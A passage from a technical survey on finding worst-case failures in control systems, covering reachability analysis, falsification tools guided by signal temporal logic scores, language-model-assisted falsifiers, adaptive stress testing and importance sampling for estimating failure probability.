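These methods usually assume constant coefficients, but the coefficients change as an aircraft lands or a rocket burns fuel. Engineers often analyse such a system separately at several moments, treating its coefficients as constant at each one. *Robustness Analysis of Linear Time-Varying Systems with Application to Aerospace Systems* (Biertümpfel, 2021) tried this on a simple launcher model, and after about 70 seconds of flight the simulated results exceeded the supposed upper bound.

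Biertümpfel instead linearises the system along its planned path and lets the coefficients vary with time. A computer then tests whether the gain from disturbance energy to final error is below some number γ. If a matrix differential equation called the Riccati equation has a solution over the whole run, the gain is below γ. The computer repeats the test with different values of γ to narrow down the lowest bound it can prove.

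Biertümpfel applied this to an airliner landing automatically in a crosswind, and compared the bounds with 10,000 random landings of the full nonlinear model in each of four test cases. No simulated landing exceeded any of the ten bounds. For the bank angle at touchdown in a tailwind, the bound was 11.29 degrees and the worst simulated value was 11.27. For the vertical speed at touchdown, the figures were 20.9 and 15.7 feet per second. Computing the bounds took 80 minutes, and running the simulations took 640.

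The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the bounds hold for the real aircraft or even for the nonlinear model, because the proof covers only the linearised one. Ten thousand landings without a violation are also consistent with a violation probability of up to 3 × 10⁻⁴. Where the bound and the worst simulated value differ widely, as they do for touchdown speed, either the bound is conservative or the random landings missed the worst case. An adversarial search of the nonlinear simulator could help decide which, because every worse landing it found would reduce the difference. For a launcher's sideways drift, the bound was 2.76 times the worst simulated value, which Biertümpfel attributes mainly to the small number of simulations.

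### The disturbance as an opponent

Reachability analysis treats the disturbance as the opponent in a game and computes every state from which the disturbance can force a failure. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The first aircraft is the system and the second is the disturbance. The unsafe set contains the states in which the aircraft are already too close and those from which the second can bring them too close whatever the first does. From any state outside this set, the first aircraft can stay safe, and the calculation also gives the manoeuvre for doing so.

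Let the system move according to dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where u is the control and d the disturbance. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure state, with a negative sign inside the failure region. The value V(x, t) is the smallest distance that occurs between time t and the end of the run, T, when the controller tries to make it as large as possible and the disturbance as small as possible. It satisfies a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

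min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, when each side makes its best choice. The term l(x) − V prevents V from exceeding the current distance, so a failure still counts if the system later recovers. A computer starts from the end of the run, where V equals l(x), and works backwards. The unsafe states are those where V is zero or negative.

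The small vehicle can be solved this way by hand, in 22 lines of arithmetic. It fails if x reaches 9. With one gust left, the adversary can force a failure from any x of at least (9 − 1)/0.9, or 8.89. With two gusts left, the threshold is (8.89 − 1)/0.9, or 8.77. With 21 left it is 0.86, and with 22 it is −0.15, which is below the starting point of zero. This confirms that the vehicle can fail in 22 steps but not in 21.

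The calculation takes so little work because the vehicle has only one state variable. For most systems, a computer has to store V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Bansal and colleagues call this growth the main obstacle to the method.

Engineers can trade accuracy for speed. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, simplify a system by treating some of its state variables as additional disturbances. This gives the opponent more freedom than it has in the real system, and they prove that the resulting approximation never labels an unsafe state safe. Paudel and Borquez use DeepReach, a newer method that avoids the grid by training a neural network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen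 states. It can handle much larger systems, but a trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so its unsafe set is not guaranteed to be correct until someone bounds the network's error.

Standard reachability also assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. Paudel and Borquez drop this assumption by including the state estimate and its uncertainty in the game, and they treat unexpected measurements as another bounded adversary. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a standard controller treated its estimate as exact. Their guarantee bounds the probability of failure at each instant, not over the whole run. If that probability is 1% at each of 100 instants, every run could still include a failure.

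### Fixed and reactive adversaries

The opponent in this game can respond to each control command as the controller issues it, but not to later commands. Wind doesn't respond to commands, but Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that, whatever the controller does, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for it.

If nothing in the system is random, an adversary that knows the controller gains nothing by reacting, because it can calculate every state and command in advance and fix its whole disturbance sequence before the run. Ho used this when testing a controller numerically, converting each reactive attack into a fixed disturbance sequence that produced the same run on replay. Reacting helps an adversary that does not know the controller, because it can respond to what it observes instead of predicting it.

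An adversary that reacts to the system is stronger than one that chooses its disturbances beforehand when the system contains unpredictable randomness. Suppose a car avoids pedestrians by swerving left or right with equal probability. A pedestrian who chooses a direction beforehand steps into its path half the time, while one who waits for the swerve can do so every time. If the car always swerves left, both pedestrians can step into its path every time. A tester should therefore choose the adversary to suit the disturbance. Other drivers react to a car, so a reactive adversary is a fair model of them. It would exaggerate the danger from wind, which doesn't react, if the car's controller is randomised.

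### An exact worst case for a controller that learns

In August 2026, Ho published an exact solution of a disturbance game in which the controller has to learn about the machine while running it. The system is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with x(0) = 0,

where u is the control, each gust w is between −1 and +1, and a is a constant that the controller knows only to be between −Δ and Δ. If Δ is 1 or more, no fixed linear rule can keep x bounded for every possible a, so the controller has to learn. Ho proved that the lowest worst-case peak any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ.

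No controller can do better. The state starts at zero, and a multiplies the state, so the first step reveals nothing about a. The first gust can still push the state at least one unit from zero. Whatever control is applied next, one of the two extreme values of a pushes the state in the same direction as that control. A second gust in that direction adds 1, leaving the state at least 1 + Δ from zero.

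The controller that achieves this bound tracks the interval of values of a consistent with the observations so far. It sets u to cancel the motion predicted by taking a to be the midpoint. If the interval has width L, the midpoint is off by at most L/2, so the next state is at most L|x|/2 + 1. A larger x also makes the next observation more informative about a, since one observation narrows the interval to a width of at most 2/|x|. Ho uses this trade-off to prove that L|x| never exceeds 2Δ, which gives the peak of 1 + Δ. With Δ = 5, the worst run goes from 0 to 1 to 6. By then the observations determine a exactly, and the controller can keep the state within 1 afterward.

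A controller that nudges the system by η at the start to learn about the unknown a raises the worst-case peak by at least ηΔ, because a multiplies the nudge before the controller can use what it has learned. With Δ = 5, a nudge of 1 raises the worst-case peak from 6 to 11.

These results hold for one state variable, exact measurements and unlimited control effort. The exact value for several variables remains open.

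### What protection against the worst case costs

Ho's optimal controller can perform poorly in mild conditions. Suppose Δ = 5, a = 1, and a single gust pushes the state to 1/6. The observations then fit every value of a in the range, so the midpoint stays at zero and the controller does nothing. The state stays at 1/6 forever, although a controller given the true value of a would remove the deviation in one step. The total deviation grows without limit, even though the deviation at each step is small. Ho also constructs controllers with the opposite fault, whose total deviation grows slowly but whose worst-case peak is infinite.

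The cost can be higher when sensors are noisy. Suppose that the small vehicle's controller removes a fraction k of the measured deviation at each step, and that the sensor is wrong by +1 or −1 at random:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t) + v(t)) + w(t).

Suppose gusts have a typical size of 0.1 but can reach 1, and all gusts and sensor errors are independent and average zero. For k up to 1, the worst-case deviation is 1 + 1/k, and the typical deviation is √((0.01 + k²)/(2k − k²)).

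| Fraction removed, k | Typical deviation | Worst-case deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 11 |
| 0.13 | 0.33 | 8.7 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

Choosing k = 1 minimises the worst case but triples the typical deviation, because the controller reacts to every sensor error. If the vehicle's deviation only has to stay below 9, k = 0.13 is enough, and the typical deviation is just 3% higher than with k = 0.10. Most of the increase in typical deviation comes from pushing the worst case lower than the specification requires. When an engineer knows the limit, it is usually better to treat it as a constraint and optimise the average within it.

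### Proofs that shorten a search

A proof that covers only part of the disturbance set can still let a search skip that part. For the small vehicle, if the first gust is downwards, x is −1 with 21 gusts left. This is below the reachability threshold of 0.86, so all two million sequences that begin this way are safe. The thresholds also show that every sequence with a later downward gust is safe, which leaves only the failing sequence to search.

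*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this idea to control software. A program with four branches that runs ten times can take more than a million paths. RampoNN arranges these paths in a tree and replaces each branch with the range of commands it can produce. It then bounds the robustness score for all runs that share the same first few branches. If the lower bound is above zero, those runs are all safe and RampoNN discards them together. An ordinary falsification tool searches the remaining runs.

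On a water tank and a car engine, this reduced the time needed to find failures by up to 98%. In one trial on the engine, RampoNN found a fault in a simple controller in 40 seconds. The programmer added a safety mode, and in about a minute RampoNN found a new fault in the switch to that mode. After a second repair, RampoNN ran for 17 minutes and found no faults.

The method works only if the bounds are tight. RampoNN models the physical system with a neural network, and Tsujio and colleagues compared computed and sampled ranges of states for two types of network. For water-tank networks of about three million parameters, the computed range was 2.5 times the size of the sampled one with their preferred type and 220 times with the common ReLU type. With ReLU networks, RampoNN could rule out almost nothing and reached the three-hour time limit without finding a failure.

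RampoNN's proofs also assume a limit on how much the network differs from the real system. If the real difference is larger, RampoNN may discard paths that contain failures. The falsification tool searches partly at random and may miss failures among the remaining paths, so finding no failures after the second repair does not prove that the system is safe.

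## How a search for a failure is built

Falsification tools like the one RampoNN relies on mostly repeat the same loop. An engineer first writes the specification in a formal language, so that a program can calculate a robustness score for any run, and describes the disturbance with a short list of numbers. The tool chooses values for these numbers, simulates the run and calculates its score. An optimiser then uses the scores so far to propose new values that should score lower. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives a general form of the loop, which ends when a score falls below zero, making the run a counterexample, or when the simulation budget runs out.

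The score can greatly reduce the number of runs a search needs. For example, the small vehicle fails only if all 22 gusts push it upwards, and its score is 9 minus its highest deviation. A search can start from any sequence, try reversing one gust at a time, and keep a reversal only if it lowers the score. Until the vehicle fails, at least one reversal always lowers the score, and every such reversal turns a downward gust upwards. The search therefore needs at most 22 improvements, with at most 22 trials for each, and finds the failure in fewer than 500 runs. Random sampling needs about 12.6 million runs for a 95% chance of finding it. If the simulator reported only pass or fail, all safe sequences would get the same result, and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

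### Turning a specification into a score

Engineers usually write these specifications in signal temporal logic (STL). Its basic statements compare a signal with a number at one moment, as in "speed ≤ 120". Longer statements join these with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that cover a period of time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for the score:

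| Statement | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed(t) |
| not P | the score of P with its sign reversed |
| P and Q | the lower of the two scores |
| P or Q | the higher of the two scores |
| always P, from a to b seconds ahead | the lowest score of P between t + a and t + b |
| eventually P, from a to b seconds ahead | the highest score of P between t + a and t + b |

"Always" takes the lowest score because one bad moment violates it, and "eventually" takes the highest because one good moment satisfies it. The operator "P until Q" requires Q to become true within the window and P to hold until then.

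Engineers can nest the operators. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition between falsification tools, lists a specification for a line of five cars. For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the distance between the last two cars must reach at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds. To score a run, a program finds the largest distance in each 30-second window, subtracts 15, and takes the lowest result across all windows.

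According to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial specifications require a countermeasure whenever some trigger occurs. In STL this is written "always (not trigger, or countermeasure)", so its score combines "always", "not" and "or".

### Ten numbers for a drive

A standard example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The disturbance is the driver's use of the throttle and brake, and the specification requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that period, by the rule for "always".

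A driver can move the pedals in infinitely many ways, so the engineer has to restrict the search to curves that a few numbers describe. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe each 50-second drive with ten numbers. Seven are control points for the throttle, each between 0 and 100, and three are control points for the brake, each between 0 and 325. The points are evenly spaced over the run, and a smooth curve joins them.

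One drive has full throttle at the first three points, no throttle afterwards and no braking. Its highest speed within the 20 seconds is 119.6, so it scores about +0.4. A drive with full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2, which makes it a counterexample. The first drive falls short because its throttle starts to drop at 16.7 seconds and reaches zero at 25. It exceeds 120 soon after the 20 seconds end, when the specification no longer applies.

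The same approach works for other disturbances. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes each input signal by a range, a number of control points and a rule for joining them. The paper's satellite model has four temperature signals with 16 control points each, so one disturbance is a list of 64 numbers. The specification requires the satellite to point within 2 degrees of its target for 24 hours.

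More control points allow more varied disturbances but enlarge the space the optimiser must search. Coarse signals are often enough. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) starts from the observation that simple signals either solve typical problems immediately or need only small changes to do so.

### Searches that use only the scores

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current disturbance and keeps it if the score falls. If the score rises by d, the search keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on. A change that raises the score by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being kept at T = 1, but only 0.7% at T = 0.1. The search can therefore leave poor regions early on, and later settles in a good one.

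Evolution strategies work with groups of candidates. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which Zhang and colleagues use, draws each group from a bell curve over all the control points and simulates every candidate in it. It then shifts the curve towards the candidates with the lowest scores and stretches it in the directions that produced them. Both methods rely on similar disturbances usually having similar scores, and may need hundreds of simulations.

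Bayesian optimisation tries to find a failure with fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far, then uses the model to predict a score and a margin of error for every untried disturbance. It next simulates a disturbance for which a low predicted score or a large margin of error makes a failure plausible. This works well if the score varies smoothly and only a few numbers describe each disturbance, but fitting an accurate model becomes difficult in high dimensions.

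Khandait and colleagues describe two variants in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox. ConBO-LS starts with 100 simulations, then searches for violations of all of a system's specifications together, dropping each one as soon as it finds a counterexample. Part-X splits the disturbance set into boxes and fits a separate model in each, so it needs the score to be continuous only within small regions. It also estimates the share of the set that leads to failure, with 95% confidence bounds. That share equals the failure probability only if every disturbance in the set is equally likely.

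### Searching a cheaper copy

Simulating a day of the satellite's operation takes about 84 minutes, so 1,500 runs would take nearly three months. For systems this slow to simulate, Menghi and colleagues built ARIsTEO, which does most of its searching on a surrogate, a fast approximation of the simulator.

ARIsTEO runs the simulator a few times and fits a surrogate model to the inputs and outputs. In the competition, it started from a single run and used a linear equation to predict each output from recent outputs and inputs. An ordinary falsification tool then searches the surrogate for a disturbance that causes a failure, and ARIsTEO tries that disturbance on the simulator. If the simulator fails too, the search is over. Otherwise the failure was spurious, and ARIsTEO uses the new run to refit the surrogate before it searches again.

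If the surrogate predicts a spurious failure, one simulation exposes the error and the result improves the surrogate. Missing a real failure is more harmful, because nothing directs the search to simulate a dangerous region that the surrogate wrongly predicts is safe.

FReaK uses a surrogate that allows a more thorough search. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, FReaK starts from one random simulation and fits a Koopman model, which adds functions of the state as extra variables so that nonlinear motion becomes approximately linear. It then computes which states the linear model can reach and uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to find the model's worst trajectory, the one with the lowest score. That trajectory may be harmless in the simulator if the model is inaccurate.

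Other tools in the competition use different kinds of surrogate. FlexiFal fits a decision tree that predicts the score from the disturbance, and samples from the branches with the lowest predictions. FalCAuN divides time and signal values into coarse steps, learns a finite-state machine that behaves like the system, and checks the machine for violations. FalCAuN can miss what happens between time steps, so the competition's independent checker rejected some of its counterexamples.

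### Following the slope

When engineers have the system's equations, they can calculate how a small change in each parameter affects the search objective. This lets the search move directly towards worse cases, even with dozens of parameters. *Robust H∞ control and worst-case search in constrained parametric space* (Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues, 2025) uses such a method to find constant parameter errors that make a system unstable or give it the highest energy gain (H-infinity norm).

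Sequential quadratic programming replaces the cost near the current point with a quadratic function and the constraints with linear ones. It solves this easier problem, moves toward the solution and repeats. The constraints matter because parameters are often linked. For example, none of a rigid body's three moments of inertia can exceed the sum of the other two, so a search that varied each one independently could return an impossible object as the worst case.

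Sequential quadratic programming normally requires a smooth objective function, but the H-infinity norm is the highest peak of a frequency response, and its slope changes abruptly when another peak becomes the highest. Kassarian and colleagues prove that these abrupt changes do not hinder a worst-case search. If two peaks are equally high, raising either raises the maximum, so the search can follow the slope of either peak. Lowering the maximum is harder, because a change that lowers one peak may raise the other.

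The method converges to points that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the usual first-order test for an optimum under constraints. Such a point may not be the worst case in the whole set, which is NP-hard to find. Kassarian and colleagues therefore sample the set at random first, then use the slopes to search from there. They demonstrate this on a mechanical system with 50 state variables and 43 uncertain parameters. After each search, they add the worst case found to a list and retune the controller to handle every case on it.

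### Choosing the disturbance step by step

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In falsification, the actions are the disturbances. The agent is a reactive adversary because it observes the system's output at each step of a run before choosing the next disturbance. If the reward came only at the end of the run, the agent would have little indication of which of its many actions had brought the system closer to failure.

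CRLFal, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, rewards its agent at every step. It uses causation monitoring, which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) proposed as a more informative way to follow a run than the ordinary score. Suppose the car reaches 110 after eight seconds and then slows down. The lowest margin so far is 10, and it stays at 10 until the speed passes 110 again. A causation monitor instead measures how close the system's current behaviour is to causing a violation. Its value changes as soon as the car speeds up, so the agent can link the reward to its latest action.

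CRLFal trains two neural networks. The actor maps the system's current output to the next disturbance, and the critic estimates the total reward that will follow. Training adjusts the actor towards disturbances for which the critic's estimate is high. The networks learn during the search, so training uses up the simulation budget, which was 100 runs in the competition. The method assumes that early runs contain enough information to train the networks, and that a program can pause the simulator at each step to set the next disturbance.

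### Using the names of the signals

An ordinary optimiser treats the throttle and brake as numbered inputs, so it needs trial runs to find that one speeds the car up and the other slows it down. A language model can infer this from their names. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, which gives a language model the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs with their scores. The model returns one new list of numbers, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

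For each earlier run, the prompt also includes a few output values and the critical time, which is the moment that determines the score. In the transmission example, this is when the car is fastest. With nested operators, it is the moment that determines the score of the innermost statement. Suppose that x must become non-negative at some point between one and three seconds after every moment in the first ten seconds. In one run, the requirement comes closest to failing at 2 seconds, for which the window runs from 3 to 5 seconds, and the value of x that determines the score occurs at 3 seconds. LLM-Falsifier reports 3 seconds as the critical time, because lowering x there lowers the score.

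On the transmission example, an open model proposed full throttle and no braking before it had any results. In its written reasoning, it started from what would violate the specification and then chose the inputs that would make the car go fast. The names of the inputs were important. A small model that received only numbered inputs and scores needed about 25 simulations on average, compared with 1.4 when it also had the names and the specification. The method is therefore much less useful when the names are meaningless or their link to the specification is indirect. The strongest model took about 82 seconds per proposal, so the method saves time only when simulations are slow.

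GLLMPro, another new tool in the 2026 competition, asks a language model for up to eight candidates at a time. A separate program discards any that are malformed, out of range or repeated before they reach the simulator. For each candidate, the model also names the earlier test it builds on and gives a short reason, so engineers can check afterwards whether the search was exploring new regions or refining old ones.

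### Adapting within a single run

All these methods simulate a system many times. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, developed a method that improves its disturbances during one run, by responding to the controller's commands. The system has to be linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the state, u the controller's command and w the disturbance. The cost at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R may change over time. The adversary calculates each disturbance from the last H commands:

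w(t) = M₁u(t−1) + M₂u(t−2) + … + M_H u(t−H)

The adversary has to find matrices M₁ to M_H that make the total cost high. At each step, it works out what the past costs would have been for any choice of these matrices, given the controller's past commands. Because the system is linear and the cost quadratic, the total is a quadratic function of the matrix entries. The adversary adds random noise to this function to avoid switching erratically between almost equal choices. It then finds the matrices, up to a fixed size, that maximise the function, and uses them to compute the next disturbance. This maximisation is a trust-region problem, one of the few kinds of optimisation problem where the global optimum can be found efficiently even when there are other local optima.

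Ghai and colleagues measure success by regret, the extra cost that the best fixed choice of matrices would have caused, judged with hindsight:

regret(T) = highest total cost of any fixed choice over T steps − total cost that the adversary caused

Over T steps, regret provably grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the system. The average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound on it falls to about a tenth when the run is a hundred times longer.

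The controller can be a black box of any complexity, but the adversary needs A and B and must observe the state. The proof also assumes that the commands and cost matrices are bounded, and that the system is stable or can be stabilized with simple feedback. The proof does not cover nonlinear systems, although Ghai and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone.

An adversary with low regret can still be far from the worst case. Regret compares it only with fixed rules of one form, and the comparison assumes that the controller would have issued the same commands under a different disturbance. Suppose that, of the deviation a vehicle has at the start of each step, 10% disappears by itself and the controller removes another 40%. In calm air, the controller's commands are zero. If they stayed at zero, a steady gust of 1 would push the vehicle almost 10 units off course, but the controller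 would respond and limit the deviation to 2. A calculation based on the old commands can therefore misjudge which disturbance is the most dangerous.

### How searches go wrong

A search that gets stuck ends without a counterexample, just as a search on a safe system does. Searches commonly get stuck because the score is flat. For example, another specification for the transmission requires the car to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, while the pedal inputs change, and the optimiser has no direction to follow.

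ATheNA, a tool based on simulated annealing, lets engineers add their own score to the automatic one. For the first-gear specification, its developers used only their own score. After studying the model, they designed it to guide the search toward inputs whose first three throttle points were close to 35%, 0% and 50%. This can work very well, but someone needs a good idea of where the failure is.

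A score can also be flat in only some directions. In the speed example, the last two throttle points come too late to affect the first 20 seconds, so an optimiser wastes simulations by varying them. Scores also have kinks, because the rules take the highest or lowest of several values, and a small change in the disturbance can change which value that is. Most falsification tools don't rely on slopes for this reason. Some researchers replace the highest and lowest values with smooth averages.

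Signals measured in different units cause the scale problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the score is the higher of

4,000 − engine speed and car speed − 20.

If the engine turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute and the car's speed is 25, the two values are 1,000 and 5, and the score is 1,000. Slowing the car to 21 brings it closer to a violation but leaves the score unchanged. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes the first value 60 times larger, although the car behaves the same.

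Rescaling the signals to similar sizes does not reliably solve this. If the specification requires the gear to be below 6 and the speed below 130, the score is the lower of the two margins. In a car with five gears, the gear margin is always between 0 and 5, so the score does not reflect the speed until the car is almost at 130. To guide the search, the speed signal would have to be scaled down until its margin is much smaller than the gear margin, but an engineer who does not know which part of the specification can fail cannot tell which signal to scale down.

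Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the parts by working on one at a time. Their search treats the choice of part as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying each part but favouring the one with the highest reward. The reward is how far the search has lowered a part's score relative to that part's earlier scores, so units cancel out.

ForeSee extends this idea to specifications with many nested parts. It calculates a numerical score for one part and checks only whether the others are true or false. If it chooses the car's speed in the engine example, the score is the lowest value of car speed − 20 among the moments when the engine exceeds 4,000. Slowing the car at such a moment can now lower the score. If the engine never turns that fast in a run, this score can't guide the search, and the engine speed is the better choice. ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search to try different parts, runs CMA-ES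 on each, and searches more on those where the score falls furthest. Comparing parts wastes time if they all have to fail together and are equally difficult.

Even a score with no flat regions can have a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse although a failure exists elsewhere. Suppose the small vehicle must also stay above −9.1, a limit it cannot reach in 22 steps. If all gusts push it downwards, it ends at −9.015 and scores 0.085. Reversing any one gust raises the score, so a search that accepts only improvements stops there. Reaching the real failure requires reversing all 22 gusts. Restarting from other random sequences or using simulated annealing at a high temperature would help, but both use simulations that could have gone to improving the best candidate.

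The disturbance set can also be too narrow to contain the failure. For the first-gear specification, the Bayesian search in Ψ-TaLiRo found no violation in ten attempts with smooth pedal curves, but succeeded in all ten when the pedals could jump every five seconds. Random sampling succeeded once in ten attempts with the smooth curves and in all ten with the jumps. A search that changed the angle-of-attack readings once every five seconds could not have found the fault behind the upset on Qantas flight 72, because that fault required spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A control point every tenth of a second could represent those spikes, but a one-minute run would then need 600 numbers for each signal.

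## Searching for likely failures and estimating how often they occur

Widening the disturbance set makes a search less likely to miss a real failure, but it also adds absurd failures, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. A serious objection to adversarial testing is that an adversary allowed to use any such disturbance will find a crash for every design, good or bad.

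Tighter bounds only partly solve this problem, because a sequence can be implausible even if every disturbance in it is ordinary. No gust in the small vehicle's failing sequence is unusual, but if gusts are independent, all 22 push upwards only once in four million runs. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, found the same problem with a simulated car turning left onto a busy road. At each time step, the driver of an approaching car could brake or accelerate (moderately or hard), switch the indicator, change plans about turning, or do nothing unusual. The disturbance model gave doing nothing unusual a probability of 97.6%, and random sampling from the model produced collisions in 0.8% of runs. Drawing all seven options equally often raised the collision rate to 5.0%, but the typical disturbance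 in these collisions was about 150 times less likely than in the earlier ones.

A better answer is to build the disturbance model into the search, so that a likely failure counts for more than an unlikely one.

### A reward for likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* does this with reinforcement learning. It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. As in CRLFal, an agent chooses the disturbances one at a time, but its reward also depends on how probable each disturbance x is in the simulator's current state s:

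for each disturbance: log p(x | s)

at the end of a run that fails: R

at the end of a run that does not fail: −d

Here p is the disturbance model, R is a constant and d is the miss distance, which measures how far the run stayed from a failure. The miss distance guides the agent before it finds a failure, as a robustness score would.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rewards for the disturbances add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. All failing runs receive the same R, so the one with the highest total reward is the most likely failure.

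This works only if R is large enough for a failing run to have a higher total than every safe one. Suppose that each gust pushes the small vehicle upwards with a probability of only 0.1. The failing sequence then has a log-probability of 22 × ln 0.1 = −50.7. In the best safe run, every gust pushes downwards. Its log-probability is 22 × ln 0.9 = −2.3 and its miss distance is 9, for a total of −11.3. With R = 30, the failing run totals −20.7, so the agent gets a higher total by keeping the vehicle safe. With R = 50, the failing run totals −0.7, which is higher than the total for the best safe run.

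### Tree search and neural networks

Many simulators do not reveal their state. The collision-avoidance software in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, for example, was a compiled program whose memory was hidden. In such cases the agent chooses a random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The same list of seeds reproduces the same run, so the agent can identify a state by the seeds that led to it and return there by replaying them.

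Monte Carlo tree search arranges these lists in a tree. At each point in the tree, it picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has tried this seed here, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has seldom tried. Because there are far too many seeds to try them all, the search adds a new one only when it has tried fewer than about N^0.85 / 2, which is 25 after 100 visits. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

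Random seeds produce plausible disturbances because the simulator draws them from the disturbance model. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a promising disturbance by changing it slightly. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network instead. The network maps the simulator's state, which the solver must be able to access, to the centre of a bell curve from which the next disturbance is drawn. Training moves the curve towards disturbances that earned high rewards, so the search can improve promising disturbances through small changes.

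Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Each solver controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Both found collisions in all three scenarios, and the network's collisions always had the higher total reward. In the first scenario, the totals were −62 for the network and −131 for tree search. Nearly all of this difference came from small, useless sensor errors, without which tree search's total would have been −71. Tree search could not remove these errors without also changing the pedestrian's path, because one seed sets every disturbance in a time step.

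The paper also reports that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but this is true in only two of the three scenarios. In the third, it needed 43% as many. The paper multiplies the tree-search counts by 100 to represent repeating the search until its result is trustworthy. Compared with a single search, the network needed about a sixth as many steps in one scenario, a sixteenth as many in another, and 43 times as many in the third.

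Neither solver was strictly searching for the most likely collision, because the reward for each disturbance was −ln(1 + M) instead of its log-probability, where M is the distance from the expected disturbance in standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, four disturbances of one standard deviation each are about 400 times likelier than one of four standard deviations and three of zero. But the second sequence gets the higher total reward, −1.6 compared with −2.8.

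In two of the scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, so the collisions gave no reason to change the car. The remaining scenario revealed a design fault. The car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it little time to brake. Searching for likely failures therefore excludes some useless ones, but not all. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

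### What the most-likely failure tells an engineer

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It reveals a weakness that engineers can repair, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, not to their total probability.

The limit also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and according to the paper, searches can stop at a local maximum. If a search returns a failure with a probability of one in a hundred million, the engineer knows only that the most likely failure is *at least* that probable, and a better search might find one a thousand times more likely.

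### Failures in one system but not in another

Engineers replacing a system often want to know where the new one is worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs both systems in parallel simulators with the same seeds. The agent gains a reward of R if the new system fails and loses R if the old one does. If the new system stays safe, the reward function subtracts its miss distance, and if the old system stays safe, it adds that system's miss distance. It also adds the log-probabilities from both simulators. *Adaptive Stress Testing* used this method to look for near-collisions that a new aircraft collision-avoidance system would allow and its predecessor would prevent.

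The failures the search returns are not always the most likely of their kind, because the reward keeps rising as the old system's miss distance grows. If the simulators measure distance in feet, an extra ten feet of miss distance offsets a 22,000-fold drop in the combined probability. Once the agent has found a difference between the two systems, giving it a fixed reward for the old system staying safe would avoid this.

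The same seed can give the two simulators different disturbances once the systems' states differ, so engineers should replay the new system's disturbances on the old one before they blame the new design.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate the total probability of failure with far fewer runs than random sampling needs. It draws disturbances from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then gives each failing run a weight that corrects for this:

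weight of run w = p(w) / q(w)

estimated failure probability = (sum of the weights of the failing runs) / (number of runs)

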